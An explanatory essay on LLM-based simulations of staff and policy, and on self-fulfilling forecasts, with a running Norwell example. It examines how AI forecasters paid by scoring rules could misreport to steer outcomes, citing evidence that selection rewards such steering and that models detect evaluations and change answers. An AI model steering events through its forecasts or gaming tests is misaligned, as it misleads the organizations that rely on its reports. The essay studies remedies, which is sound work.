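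CVS Health (2026) describes the simulations as a way to choose what to test on real customers, not a replacement for testing. In a pilot with Simile, the polling company Gallup is comparing simulated answers with those of its human panel. Early results were close enough for Gallup to continue, particularly on questions similar to those in the original interviews. Gallup is still measuring how much accuracy falls as questions become less similar to those in the interviews.

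Simulations of a firm's own staff are at an earlier stage. In *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) propose building an agent for each consenting employee from HR records and psychological questionnaires. The agent could then be updated with calendar data, such as that the employee had spent the morning in meetings. A firm with three plans for introducing an AI tool could test all three on the same simulated workforce, then pilot the best one with real employees.

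Simulations of whole institutions are also prototypes. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) presents PolicyCast, which compares how simulated organizations behave with dated records. In the case of the 2024 pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US program that gives researchers access to computing power, the simulated Nvidia and Microsoft proposed a partnership with each other, whereas the real companies had made separate commitments to the government's program. The paper also cites a review in which 15 of 35 studies of generative agents relied only on subjective judgments of realism rather than such comparisons.

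### Past answers and real effects

High accuracy may show only that twins repeat what people have already said. In one study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports that the agents matched people's answers to a long-running American survey 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

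A digital twin's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers calculate it. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which covers 19 studies of twins and their human counterparts, defines accuracy as 100 percent minus the average error, measured as a percentage of the scale's width. Suppose that employees rate their job from 1 to 7, with equal numbers answering 3, 4 and 5. A twin that always answers 4 is 89 percent accurate by this measure, although it can't tell any two employees apart. The study therefore also reports the correlation between twins' and people's answers.

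An organization choosing a rule needs to know how it would change what people do. Suppose 30 percent of Norwell's staff would resign without a new rota and 27 percent with it, while a simulation predicts 28 and 29 percent. Both forecasts are within two points of the truth, but Norwell would reject the rota because they wrongly show it increasing resignations.

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 ways of influencing climate beliefs and behavior. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, compared with 23 to 24 for simple regressions. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates.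 When Li and Ji gave the models answers from similar people, the simulated answers became more realistic, but the errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine comparisons. Tuning a simulation to match past surveys could therefore make it less reliable for choosing a policy.

The strongest evidence for simulation comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a *Nature* study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar. The researchers collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants under each condition, and its predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as the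 pooled predictions of human forecasters. It can't simply have remembered the results, because the correlation stayed high for studies that were still unpublished when its training data ended.

GPT-4 was better at ranking the effects than at predicting their size. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that its predicted effects were around twice the real ones. This overestimation matters less to a firm choosing between two messages than to one deciding whether either is worth its cost. The correlations between predicted and real effects were lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of experts.

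*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated people reproduced the direction of effects in foreign-policy experiments, including ones on groups, but could get the size of those effects wrong. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of main effects but only 47 percent of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Organizations often need to know about interactions, such as whether a bonus works for drivers but not for office staff. The same paper reports about 78 percent accuracy in predicting the results of 276 field experiments, although *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that such accuracy was uneven and lower for studies on gender or outside the West.

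Predicting what people do seems harder than predicting what they say. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) used two trials, in Sweden and rural Ghana, that measured COVID-19 vaccination from official records. In the Swedish data they held back for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models they had trained on other vaccination studies and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

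Batistoni and colleagues then trained the models on pilot data from a fifth of each trial's participants. This brought the predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones, but the models had not learned what the treatments do. Their typical error in predicting the effects of the five Swedish treatments was 2.3 to 3.0 points, while a forecast that no treatment would have any effect was off by 2.3 points. The Ghana pilot was itself misleading. The larger of two cash payments seemed to lower vaccination by 6.9 points in the pilot, but raised it by 11.2 points in the villages held back for testing.

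The model Qwen3 32B came within about 2 points of the Ghanaian effects without any pilot data. Its developers trained it after the trial's results came out, so its training data may have included them. The Ghanaian trial is also so small that chance differences between villages could give even a perfect forecast a typical error of up to 14.3 points, which means the trial could hardly distinguish an excellent model from a useless one.

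### Reasons or past patterns

Defenders of simulation accept that matching old data proves little. They argue that a language model has learned people's reasons for acting as they do, and that those reasons still apply when the rules change. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) illustrates the idea with a game in which people decide how much of $20 to give away, and most give $6 to $9. An agent told to give a random amount from $6 to $9 would match them perfectly, but that instruction would make no sense in a $5 game, while an agent told that it is "self-interested but fair" could play either game.

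They tested this with a game in which each player asks for an amount of money and gets a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. They wrote instructions telling agents to reason at different strategic depths, then found the mixture of agents that best fit a sample of fewer than 200 human choices. Months later they defined 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people play them. On average, the agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as the same language model did without the instructions. The agents also assigned 1.38 times as much as the game-theoretic equilibrium and 1.48 times as much as a standard model of players with limited foresight. Agents based on personality types or historical figures sometimes matched one version of the original game but failed on others.

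This is good evidence that reasons can transfer, at least between simple games that people play for the first time. But Manning and Horton knew which theory was relevant, and their statistical guarantee covers only games from the collection they defined. Norwell isn't drawing its new rule at random from a collection of rules it has already tested, and it may not know whether money, fairness or fear of losing face will decide how its staff react.

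Critics reply that the models mostly repeat patterns in their data. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to training text that is mainly English and Western. It cites studies in which models were more accurate about the United States than about Japan or South Africa. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) criticizes a practice called "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and then treat simulated people as interchangeable with real ones in another.

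For the vaccination trials, the models' prompts named each participant's village. After training on the Ghanaian pilot, the models reproduced its effects in the pilot villages but hardly at all elsewhere, because they had learned to associate the effects with the villages' names rather than with the description of the treatment.

Li and Ji tested the same question by rewriting the climate messages to argue the opposite. The simulated people's beliefs generally shifted as expected, but their actions showed no consistent change. The correlation between belief and action was only 0.11 among real participants but 0.39 in the simulation, as if the model had derived people's actions from their beliefs. When Li and Ji told the model to reason from a psychological theory that links values to behavior, the correlation rose to 0.75. But the instruction also cut the average error in the predicted effects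 from about 9 points to between 5.4 and 5.8. That partly supports Manning and Horton, since a theory helped even though it tied the simulated people's actions too closely to their beliefs. The regressions were still more accurate, with average errors of 4.3 to 4.4 points.

Most of these tests used GPT-4, GPT-4o or small models, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer models may do better. A better model would still need testing on the effects of rules it hasn't seen.

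*LLM Economist* makes the bolder claim that its design mitigates the Lucas critique. Its simulated workers periodically vote on who should be the planner, so the tax rules change along with the economy. This helps with one objection to Lucas's remedy, which is that people don't expect any policy to last forever. But it doesn't show that simulated workers react to a new tax as real workers would.

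### Staff who know about their twins

Real employees also react to being simulated. Suppose Norwell's simulator forecasts that 10 percent of staff would resign under rota A and 12 percent under rota B. Some employees prefer B and know that the firm builds their twins from a questionnaire. If 5 percent of staff would stay under either rota but answer so that their twins quit under A, the forecast for A rises to 15 percent and Norwell chooses B. Vaid and Whillans want vendors to show that people can't easily manipulate the forecasts.

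They also want firms to ask for consent, but employees who agree may trust management more than those who refuse. If 60 percent of Norwell's staff agree, and 5 percent of them would resign under a new rule compared with 20 percent of the others, a simulation of only those who agreed would forecast 5 percent resignations when the true figure is 11 percent.

In experiments on people, researchers usually hide the exact purpose so that participants don't act to please them. This may not work with the twins. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that advanced language models can recognize a test, infer its purpose and change their answers, so a twin might behave like an employee who knows what the experiment is for.

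### The forecast that the simulation leaves out

Even a simulation that perfectly predicts how people respond to a rule can recommend the wrong one if the forecast changes what they do. In *Agentic Digital Twins*, Burr, Enzer and colleagues (2026) apply the theory of performative prediction to this problem and argue that even a passive tool, such as a navigation app, can shape the patterns it represents. Koaik and colleagues' prompts give each simulated resident a persona, the date and the strictness of the rules, but no forecast, so the residents can't react to a public prediction that nearly everyone will stay home. Vaid and Whillans recommend showing employees the predicted effects of a restructuring before it begins, but their design doesn't include how employees react to those predictions.

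Suppose Norwell wants drivers to cover for absent colleagues and is considering three voluntary schemes. The number of drivers who join may depend on how many they expect to join. Unless someone tells them otherwise, they expect 30 percent.

- If Norwell simply appeals for help, drivers who expect others to respond feel less needed, and the share who join is 80% − 0.8 × the expected share.
- If it pays a bonus, 50 percent join whatever they expect.
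- If it sets up a pool for swapping shifts, joining is worthwhile only if many others do, and the share is 15% + 0.8 × the expected share.

The simulated drivers have seen no forecast, so they too expect 30 percent. Assume they are otherwise exactly like the real drivers. Norwell announces each scheme with the simulator's forecast, and the real drivers believe it.

| Scheme | Simulator's forecast | Share who join after hearing it | Forecast that would be correct |
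|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 56% | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Bonus | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pool | 39% | 46.2% | 75% |

The fixed points in the last column rank the schemes in the opposite order from the simulator. Norwell follows the simulator and tries the appeal, which does much worse than predicted. Norwell then switches to the bonus, the simulator's second choice, and 50 percent join, as forecast. Because this forecast was accurate, Norwell has no reason to look further and never finds out that the pool could have attracted 75 percent.

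To avoid this, Norwell could put the forecast into the simulated drivers' prompts, run the simulation again, and repeat until the forecast and the response agree. For the pool, the figures would start at 39, 46.2, 52 and 56.6 percent and come within a point of 75 after 17 reruns. Norwell could do this before announcing anything, whereas learning from real outcomes would take a new announcement for every step. Some simulations already pass messages between agents, and a forecast could spread the same way. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes an emergency-preparedness simulation in which agents decide each round whether to evacuate or spread information, and every message reaches a random 70 percent of them.

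The calculation works only if simulated drivers react to a forecast as strongly as real ones do. In Ashokkumar's survey experiments, GPT-4 predicted effects roughly twice as large as the real ones. If Norwell's simulator made the same error, the true figure for the pool would be 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the correct forecast would be 25 percent. Norwell would announce 75 percent, but only 45 percent would join, and the bonus would have been the better choice.

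Norwell could instead keep its forecasts secret. Drivers would keep expecting 30 percent, and all three of the simulator's original forecasts would be right. But only 39 percent would join the pool, because its success depends on drivers believing that others will join. Secrecy might not last either, since drivers who know that Norwell launches only schemes its simulator favors can guess the forecast was high.

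## Forecasters rewarded for being right

Norwell's simulator went wrong because it left out the effect of its own forecast. A forecaster who understood that effect could allow for it and announce a figure that comes true. But a forecaster who is paid for accuracy will usually earn more by announcing a different figure, because the score also improves when the announcement makes events easier to predict.

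A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The quadratic rule, or Brier score, penalizes forecasters by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic rule scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and developers use a version of it to train large language models. Both rules are strictly proper as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

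### A project that may finish late

Norwell is replacing the software that sorts its parcels, and it asks a consultant how likely the project is to finish late. If the forecast is p and the true chance of delay is q, the expected quadratic penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the project is. It is largest when q is 50 percent and shrinks to zero as the outcome becomes certain. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting. If q doesn't depend on the forecast, the consultant can reduce only this penalty, and does best by reporting q.

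Now suppose that Norwell's staff see the forecast. When they hear that a delay is likely, they give up on the deadline and turn to other work, so the chance of delay becomes

f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p.

The honest forecast is the fixed point, 60 percent, because 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.6. If the consultant says 65 percent instead, the true chance rises to 61.25 percent. The forecast is then 3.75 points too high, but the project's outcome is slightly more predictable, which lowers the expected penalty by more than the error raises it. The 65 percent forecast has the lowest expected penalty of any.

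If staff respond twice as strongly, so that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the honest forecast is still 60 percent. But every increase in the forecast now lowers the penalty, so the consultant does best by saying that the project is certain to be late.

| Chance of delay after forecast p | Forecast | True chance of delay | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 + 0.25p | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 0.45 + 0.25p | 65% | 61.25% | 0.239 |
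| 0.45 + 0.25p | 100% | 70% | 0.300 |
| 0.3 + 0.5p | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 0.3 + 0.5p | 80% | 70% | 0.220 |
| 0.3 + 0.5p | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

In a hundred projects with the stronger response, the consultant who always says 100 percent causes 20 more delays than an honest one and gets a better score. Norwell would soon notice that a fifth of the "certain" delays never happened. Catching the consultant who says 65 percent when the true probability is 61.25 percent would take nearly 700 similar projects, the number needed for that gap to exceed twice the sampling error.

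Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derived the best report under the quadratic rule when the true chance moves toward the forecast. The best report is higher than the honest forecast when that forecast is above 50 percent, and lower when it is below. With the weaker response and an honest forecast of 40 percent, the consultant would report 35 percent, and slightly fewer projects would be late. The rule therefore rewards the consultant for reporting more certainty, whether or not that helps Norwell.

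The incentive is more worrying when a warning helps people prevent the problem. Suppose managers respond to a forecast of delay by adding staff, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. The honest forecast is again 60 percent, but the consultant scores best by reporting 57.5 percent, which leaves the true chance at 61.25 percent. The consultant gains by playing down the danger because a warning that managers act on makes the outcome harder to predict.

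### Why honesty is almost never the best report

Changing to another proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule, there are cases where only one forecast is honest and a different one scores better. They also prove that if people's response to the forecast is a smooth function drawn at random from a broad class, the probability that the highest-scoring forecast is honest is zero, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 100 percent.

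Under the quadratic rule, the expected penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the error, so the penalty for a misreport of one percentage point is only a hundredth of the penalty for a misreport of ten. The effect on the project's predictability grows roughly in proportion to the misreport. A small enough misreport in the right direction therefore raises the forecaster's expected score, unless people don't respond at all to small changes in the forecast or the true chance is exactly 50 percent.

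Oesterheld and colleagues also give a limit on how wrong the best report can be. For a yes-or-no question under the quadratic rule, the gap between the best report and the truth is at most the slope of f times the report's distance from 50 percent. The best report is therefore nearly honest if the forecast hardly affects the outcome. For the consultant who says 65 percent, the limit is 0.25 × 15, or 3.75 points, which equals the error in the example.

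For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the error as small as the organization likes, if it knows a limit on how strongly people respond to the forecast. The stakes in these rules grow exponentially with the forecast. Such a rule could hold the error on Norwell's project to one percentage point with the weaker response, but a small misreport would cost the consultant more than 60 times as much near 67 percent as near 50. With the stronger response, it would cost more than 4,000 times as much. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has similarly lopsided stakes. An AI trained with such a rule might forecast far less accurately near 50 percent, and a human forecaster might earn cents in one range and millions of dollars in another.

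With three possible outcomes, such as finishing early, on time or late, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast's influence is small, the error is at least proportional to that influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts under the quadratic rule to see how large the errors might be. For yes-or-no questions, the best report could be wrong by as much as 25 percentage points when the slope was 0.5. They also generated 1,000 random responses for questions with five outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished. The average error was equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. These simulations show that sizable errors don't require unusual numbers, but they can't establish how large the errors would be at a real firm because the responses were random rather than measured in an organization.

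### Whether a trained AI would do the same

The consultant knew how staff would respond and wanted the fee. The argument that an AI trained to forecast accurately would also steer events depends on four premises:

1. The AI's forecast affects the outcome against which someone scores it.
2. Some dishonest forecast has a better expected score than the honest one.
3. Training or selection rewards the whole of that better score, including the part that comes from changing the outcome.
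4. The AI, or the process that selects it, can find such a forecast.

The first premise holds for many forecasts inside organizations, though not for weather forecasts, for example. When it does hold, Oesterheld and colleagues' theorem makes the second premise hard to deny, and most of the disagreement is about the third.

Ordinary training takes the recorded outcomes as given and moves the forecasts toward them, so it doesn't reward a forecast for changing the outcome. With the weaker response, repeated retraining settles at the honest 60 percent. It never reaches 65, because it never compares the results of forecasting 60 with the results of forecasting 65. If the developer instead tried both forecasts on real projects and reinforced whichever scored better, the AI could learn to say 65.

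Oesterheld and colleagues show that several other methods lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts for the same reason. One is a prediction market in which each trader is too small to move the price much. When any of several forecasts would come true if made, as in the bank-run example, the starting point determines which one these methods reach, even if another would score better.

Training a model on questions that have already been settled can reward accuracy without letting its forecasts affect the outcomes. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) did this with questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model, limited to information from before a cutoff date, produced several forecasts for each question along with its reasoning. The researchers then ranked pairs of forecasts by how close they came to the outcome and trained the model on the rankings.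 If the answer was no, for example, a forecast of 5 percent ranked above one of 10 percent.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases a safety argument on this difference. It proposes "consequence-invariant" training, in which every update depends only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions. The resulting AI may predict the effects of its own forecasts, but training never favors it for having caused them. To be dangerous, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few of the models training could produce would do this, and that nothing in the training pushes toward those few. Under these assumptions, they prove that a dangerous model is unlikely. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse accurate forecasts. It also depends on sorting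 the training text into facts and people's claims. The paper states requirements for that step but doesn't yet have a finished method.

The third premise could still hold in less obvious ways. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that an AI might learn to search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. If it learned this from historical data, the search would do no harm until someone deployed the AI where its forecasts could affect outcomes. Developers or customers might also keep the models that score best after deployment, which rewards any steering those models happen to do.

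Training on past data also doesn't determine which forecast the AI should give when any of several would come true if given. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out an earlier version of Bengio's proposal, acknowledges that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to make.

### Looking for hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning programs would find a way to change their own data without being asked. In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. A program that exploits this makes a larger error now to get a smaller one later.

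Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never used the loophole. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The measure of error stayed the same, but large populations now often learned to use the loophole. A program's score included the benefit of its earlier predictions, so selection could favor programs that had made their own data easier to predict. More frequent selection and larger populations made programs more likely to learn the loophole.

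In a second test, programs played a game in which each choice affected the next round's reward, although they were supposed to consider only the current round. Q-learning, a common learning method, failed this test in three of five runs, even without selection between copies. It tended to repeat its choices, so it credited the current choice with rewards that the previous one had produced.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the programs between copies of the environment, so that each program's investment benefited whichever program came next. In most settings, the programs then used the loophole about as often as they did under ordinary training. The remedy didn't work well in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, in which showing people an article increased their interest in that topic and could drive other users away. Population-based training made the recommender more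 accurate, but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The recommender changed its audience more than an equally accurate recommender trained the ordinary way only when accuracy exceeded 60 percent.

A firm can create the same kind of selection by choosing between vendors. Suppose Norwell tries two AI forecasting services, one honest and one that always gives the best-scoring forecast, and keeps the one with the lower average penalty. With the weaker response, each service would have to forecast about 79,000 projects before the difference in average penalties exceeded twice the sampling error, so Norwell's choice would be nearly random. With the stronger response, about 420 projects would be enough. Norwell will never run that many software projects, but a vendor that compares versions of its model across thousands of client firms could reach that number quickly.

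Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on the large language models of 2025 or 2026. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behavior, which would make such a test harder to design. The 2020 experiments therefore show that selection can reward steering in small programs with an easy loophole, but not how often steering happens in the AI forecasters that organizations now use.

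### How good AI forecasters are

The fourth premise, that the AI can find a forecast that will be rewarded, has become more plausible as AI forecasting has improved. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and to 0.26, a statistical tie, in the summer. Ranked individually, professionals still took the top four places that summer, but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

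Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. De Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind a year later, in August, when a bot was leading the summer contest (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, but the comparison relies on human forecasts last collected in 2024.

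These contests mostly ask about public events that a contestant's forecast is unlikely to affect. To steer Norwell's project, an AI would have to know how the chance of delay depends on what it says, which is a question about cause and effect. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

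Even a good conditional forecast may reveal little about causes. In Alexander's example, a bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election, so a Democratic win could predict a bad economy without causing it. To test causal forecasts directly, researchers are using the strategy game Freeciv, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Until those tests produce results, an AI's record in ordinary forecasting contests is weak evidence of how well it could steer people. But a selection process could favor steering even if the AI doesn't understand why it works.

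### Scoring only the forecasts nobody saw

An organization could also audit forecasters and penalize them according to how far they misreport, an option Chan considers. A larger penalty brings the forecaster's best report closer to the truth, but if the forecaster is also paid by a proper scoring rule, no finite penalty makes that report fully honest unless the true chance is 50 percent. Paying a flat fee and auditing would make it fully honest. But to audit a forecast about the late project, Norwell would have to know the true chance of delay, and then it wouldn't need a consultant. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

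In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a different solution, the counterfactual oracle. The organization seals some forecasts at random before anyone reads them, and scores only those. Since a sealed forecast can't influence the outcome it predicts, the forecaster can't improve its score by trying to steer that outcome.

Suppose Norwell's project has a 50 percent chance of being late if nobody sees a forecast, and Norwell seals one forecast in ten. The consultant doesn't know which forecasts Norwell will seal, so the best report is always 50 percent. But when staff read that forecast and respond weakly, the true chance is 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 57.5 percent. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this kind of answer describes a situation its readers are no longer in.

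The objection matters less when an organization wants to know what will happen if it does nothing. Norwell needs that forecast to decide which employees should get a retention offer, and sealing some forecasts is a good way to reward accuracy. But it means Norwell must make one decision in ten without a forecast. A hospital that sealed a tenth of its sepsis warnings would leave some patients without a warning that might have saved them. Scoring is also slow, since with 20 projects a year Norwell would score only two forecasts and could hardly tell a good consultant from a lucky one.

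Heitzig prefers to let the forecast influence people but not let the forecaster choose among several forecasts that would come true. The AI would report a range calculated by a rule fixed in advance. For simple yes-or-no questions, and under a mild assumption about how people respond, one end of the range is the chance of the event if nobody gets an answer, and the other is the fixed point that repeated corrections would reach. For Norwell's project, the range is 50 to 60 percent. A range is less helpful to a manager deciding whether to hire more staff, and the AI would have to estimate how people would react to every range it might report. Heitzig also notes that a proper scoring rule for ranges is hard to design.

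### Paying forecasters to beat each other

Scoring forecasters against each other also removes the gain from steering. Suppose Norwell hires two consultants, posts the average of their forecasts, and pays each according to how much lower their penalty is than the other's. The project's unpredictability, q(1 − q), adds the same amount to both penalties and cancels out, so neither consultant can gain by making the project more predictable. With the weaker response, if one consultant says 60 percent, the other does best by saying 60 percent too.

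Hudson studies this kind of zero-sum scoring for decisions between several options. Norwell might ask for a forecast on each contractor it could hire, then choose the one with the best chance of finishing on time. Even if Norwell scores the forecast for the contractor it hires, a single consultant can still gain by influencing the choice.

An example that Hudson takes from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm also works for contractors. Suppose contractor A has a 50 percent chance of finishing on time and contractor B has 25 percent. If the consultant reports both honestly, Norwell hires A, and the consultant's expected score under the logarithmic rule is −0.69. If the consultant says that A's chance is only 20 percent, Norwell hires B, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because B's result is easier to predict than A's. Norwell never finds out how A would have done. Othman and Sandholm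 proved that when an organization always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule for a single forecaster can guarantee the right choice unless it treats some outcomes as better than others.

With two competing consultants, Norwell can believe the more favorable forecast for each contractor. If a dishonest consultant says 20 percent for A and an honest one says 50, Norwell still hires A, and under the quadratic rule the dishonest consultant expects a penalty 0.09 higher than the honest one's. Exaggerating B's chances to 60 percent would get B hired, but the expected penalty would be about 0.12 higher than an honest rival's. Hudson proves that in every Nash equilibrium Norwell hires the best contractor and receives honest forecasts for that contractor. Among rules that treat all outcomes, options and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules achieve this.

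In Hudson's experiments, small neural networks forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision maker. Hudson deliberately let training reward the networks for influencing the decision, and without zero-sum scoring they learned to do so. They became very accurate about the chosen action, but less accurate about the actions overall and less useful to the decision maker. Zero-sum scoring prevented this and also removed the behavior from networks that had already learned it, even when the two competing forecasts came from a network and a slightly altered copy of it.

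The method requires Norwell to use a second forecaster and to keep believing the more favorable forecast when the two disagree. Forecasts for the contractors Norwell doesn't hire may still be wrong. Hudson's proofs also assume that the forecasters have the same information. A better-informed consultant might gain by steering Norwell toward a contractor the rival knows little about. Two copies of one AI would have the same information, but they would probably also make the same mistakes, and comparing their forecasts can't reveal those.

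Zero-sum scoring of conditional forecasts also depends on how well Norwell describes its options. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify what to order. A forecaster could still persuade the professor to order something cheap by predicting a disappointing meal. More detailed options reduce this influence, and the number of comparisons needed grows only slowly with the number of options. But each option still requires a good conditional forecast, which AI systems seem to make less well.

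### Choosing partly at random

Norwell could keep a single consultant if it sometimes hired the contractor that looked worse. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that an organization can reward accurate forecasts for every option if each has some chance of being chosen. The method divides the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it.

Suppose Norwell hires the contractor with the better forecast 95 percent of the time and the other contractor 5 percent of the time, or one time in 20, but counts the score from the rarer choice 20 times as much. On average, the consultant's forecasts for A and B then count equally, whichever contractor Norwell prefers. Saying 20 percent for A no longer helps the consultant avoid being scored on A, and it adds 0.09 to the expected quadratic penalty.

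Norwell makes some worse decisions as a result. Hiring B instead of A lowers the chance of finishing on time from 50 percent to 25, so doing it 5 percent of the time causes about 1.25 extra late projects in every hundred. Norwell could choose B less often, but then the few scores on B would count even more and chance would affect the consultant's pay more. Training an AI this way would also take far more projects. And Norwell has to set the probabilities exactly and accept the result of the draw, even when managers are sure it is a mistake.

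If the organization knows exactly what it wants, it can avoid randomizing by letting the forecaster choose the option and paying in proportion to the value of the result. In 2020 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed that this can lead to the best choice. But Norwell would have to put a value on every outcome, including an on-time project that is over budget or leaves its staff exhausted. Paying this way also gives the forecaster a stake in what happens. Hudson warns that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the organization values or how honestly it reports the result.

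Random choice may be unacceptable for a hospital, since it can't give patients a treatment it expects to harm them just to keep its forecasters honest. Hudson shows that with competing forecasters, an organization can limit the random choice to options it would be willing to choose. A hospital could then randomize between two treatments that both seem reasonable and never use a third that all the forecasters predict would be dangerous. It would have a reason to trust the forecasts for the first two, but if the forecasters were all wrong about the third, it would have no results to correct them with.

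## Measuring and limiting a prediction's effect

A hospital can choose partly at random between two treatments to keep its forecasters honest. An organization can also randomize who sees a forecast to test whether the forecast changes what happens. Without such a test, Norwell can't tell whether its scores prevented 15 resignations or were wrong.

### Hiding scores at random

The most direct way to measure a prediction's effect is to calculate a score for everyone and show only some of the scores. From 2017 to 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, calculated a Public Safety Assessment score in every case and randomly chose whether to show it to the judge. The score estimates the risk that a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or commit a crime. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that seeing the scores hardly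 changed judges' decisions overall, though judges became more lenient toward women. Defendants' behavior over the next two years also hardly differed between cases where the judge saw the score and cases where the judge didn't.

Because the judges saw scores for a randomly chosen set of cases, the two sets should have been alike in every other way. Any difference too large to be luck would have come from showing the score. The researchers also had a record of each decision, so they could see where the effect stopped. Judges mostly decided as they would have without the score, so it could have little effect on defendants.

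This kind of trial can mislead if people in one group affect people in the other, which statisticians call interference. Suppose 400 Norwell employees each have a 30 percent chance of resigning, an offer cuts that to 15 percent, and managers can afford 100 offers. Without scores, managers spread the offers evenly and 105 people resign. Norwell then shows managers the scores of half these employees, and all 100 offers go to that half. The resignation rate is 22.5 percent in the half with visible scores and 30 percent in the other half. The scores seem to have lowered the rate by 7.5 percentage points, but 105 people still resign, because the scores only moved offers from one half to the other.

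Liu and colleagues mention a digital health program that did well in a pilot but failed in a larger trial. The organization had few staff, so each extra patient meant slower help for the rest.

Interference can also hide an effect. A judge who has seen many scores may learn which defendants tend to score high and apply that knowledge when the score is hidden. At Norwell, when one of three offices gave up its scores, resignations fell equally in all three.

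A small organization may also have too few people to get a clear answer. If Norwell hid the scores of 50 of its 100 high scorers, it would expect about 15 resignations among those 50 and 7 or 8 among the other 50. That difference is only 1.8 times its standard error, so Norwell would have to combine at least two years of results.

### Randomizing whole schools

A cluster trial randomizes groups, such as schools or depots, so that staff get scores for everyone in their group or for no one. The measured effect therefore includes any interference within a school, such as pupils competing for a counselor's time. It is the effect of introducing the whole system, including its training and meetings, not the effect of one pupil's score.

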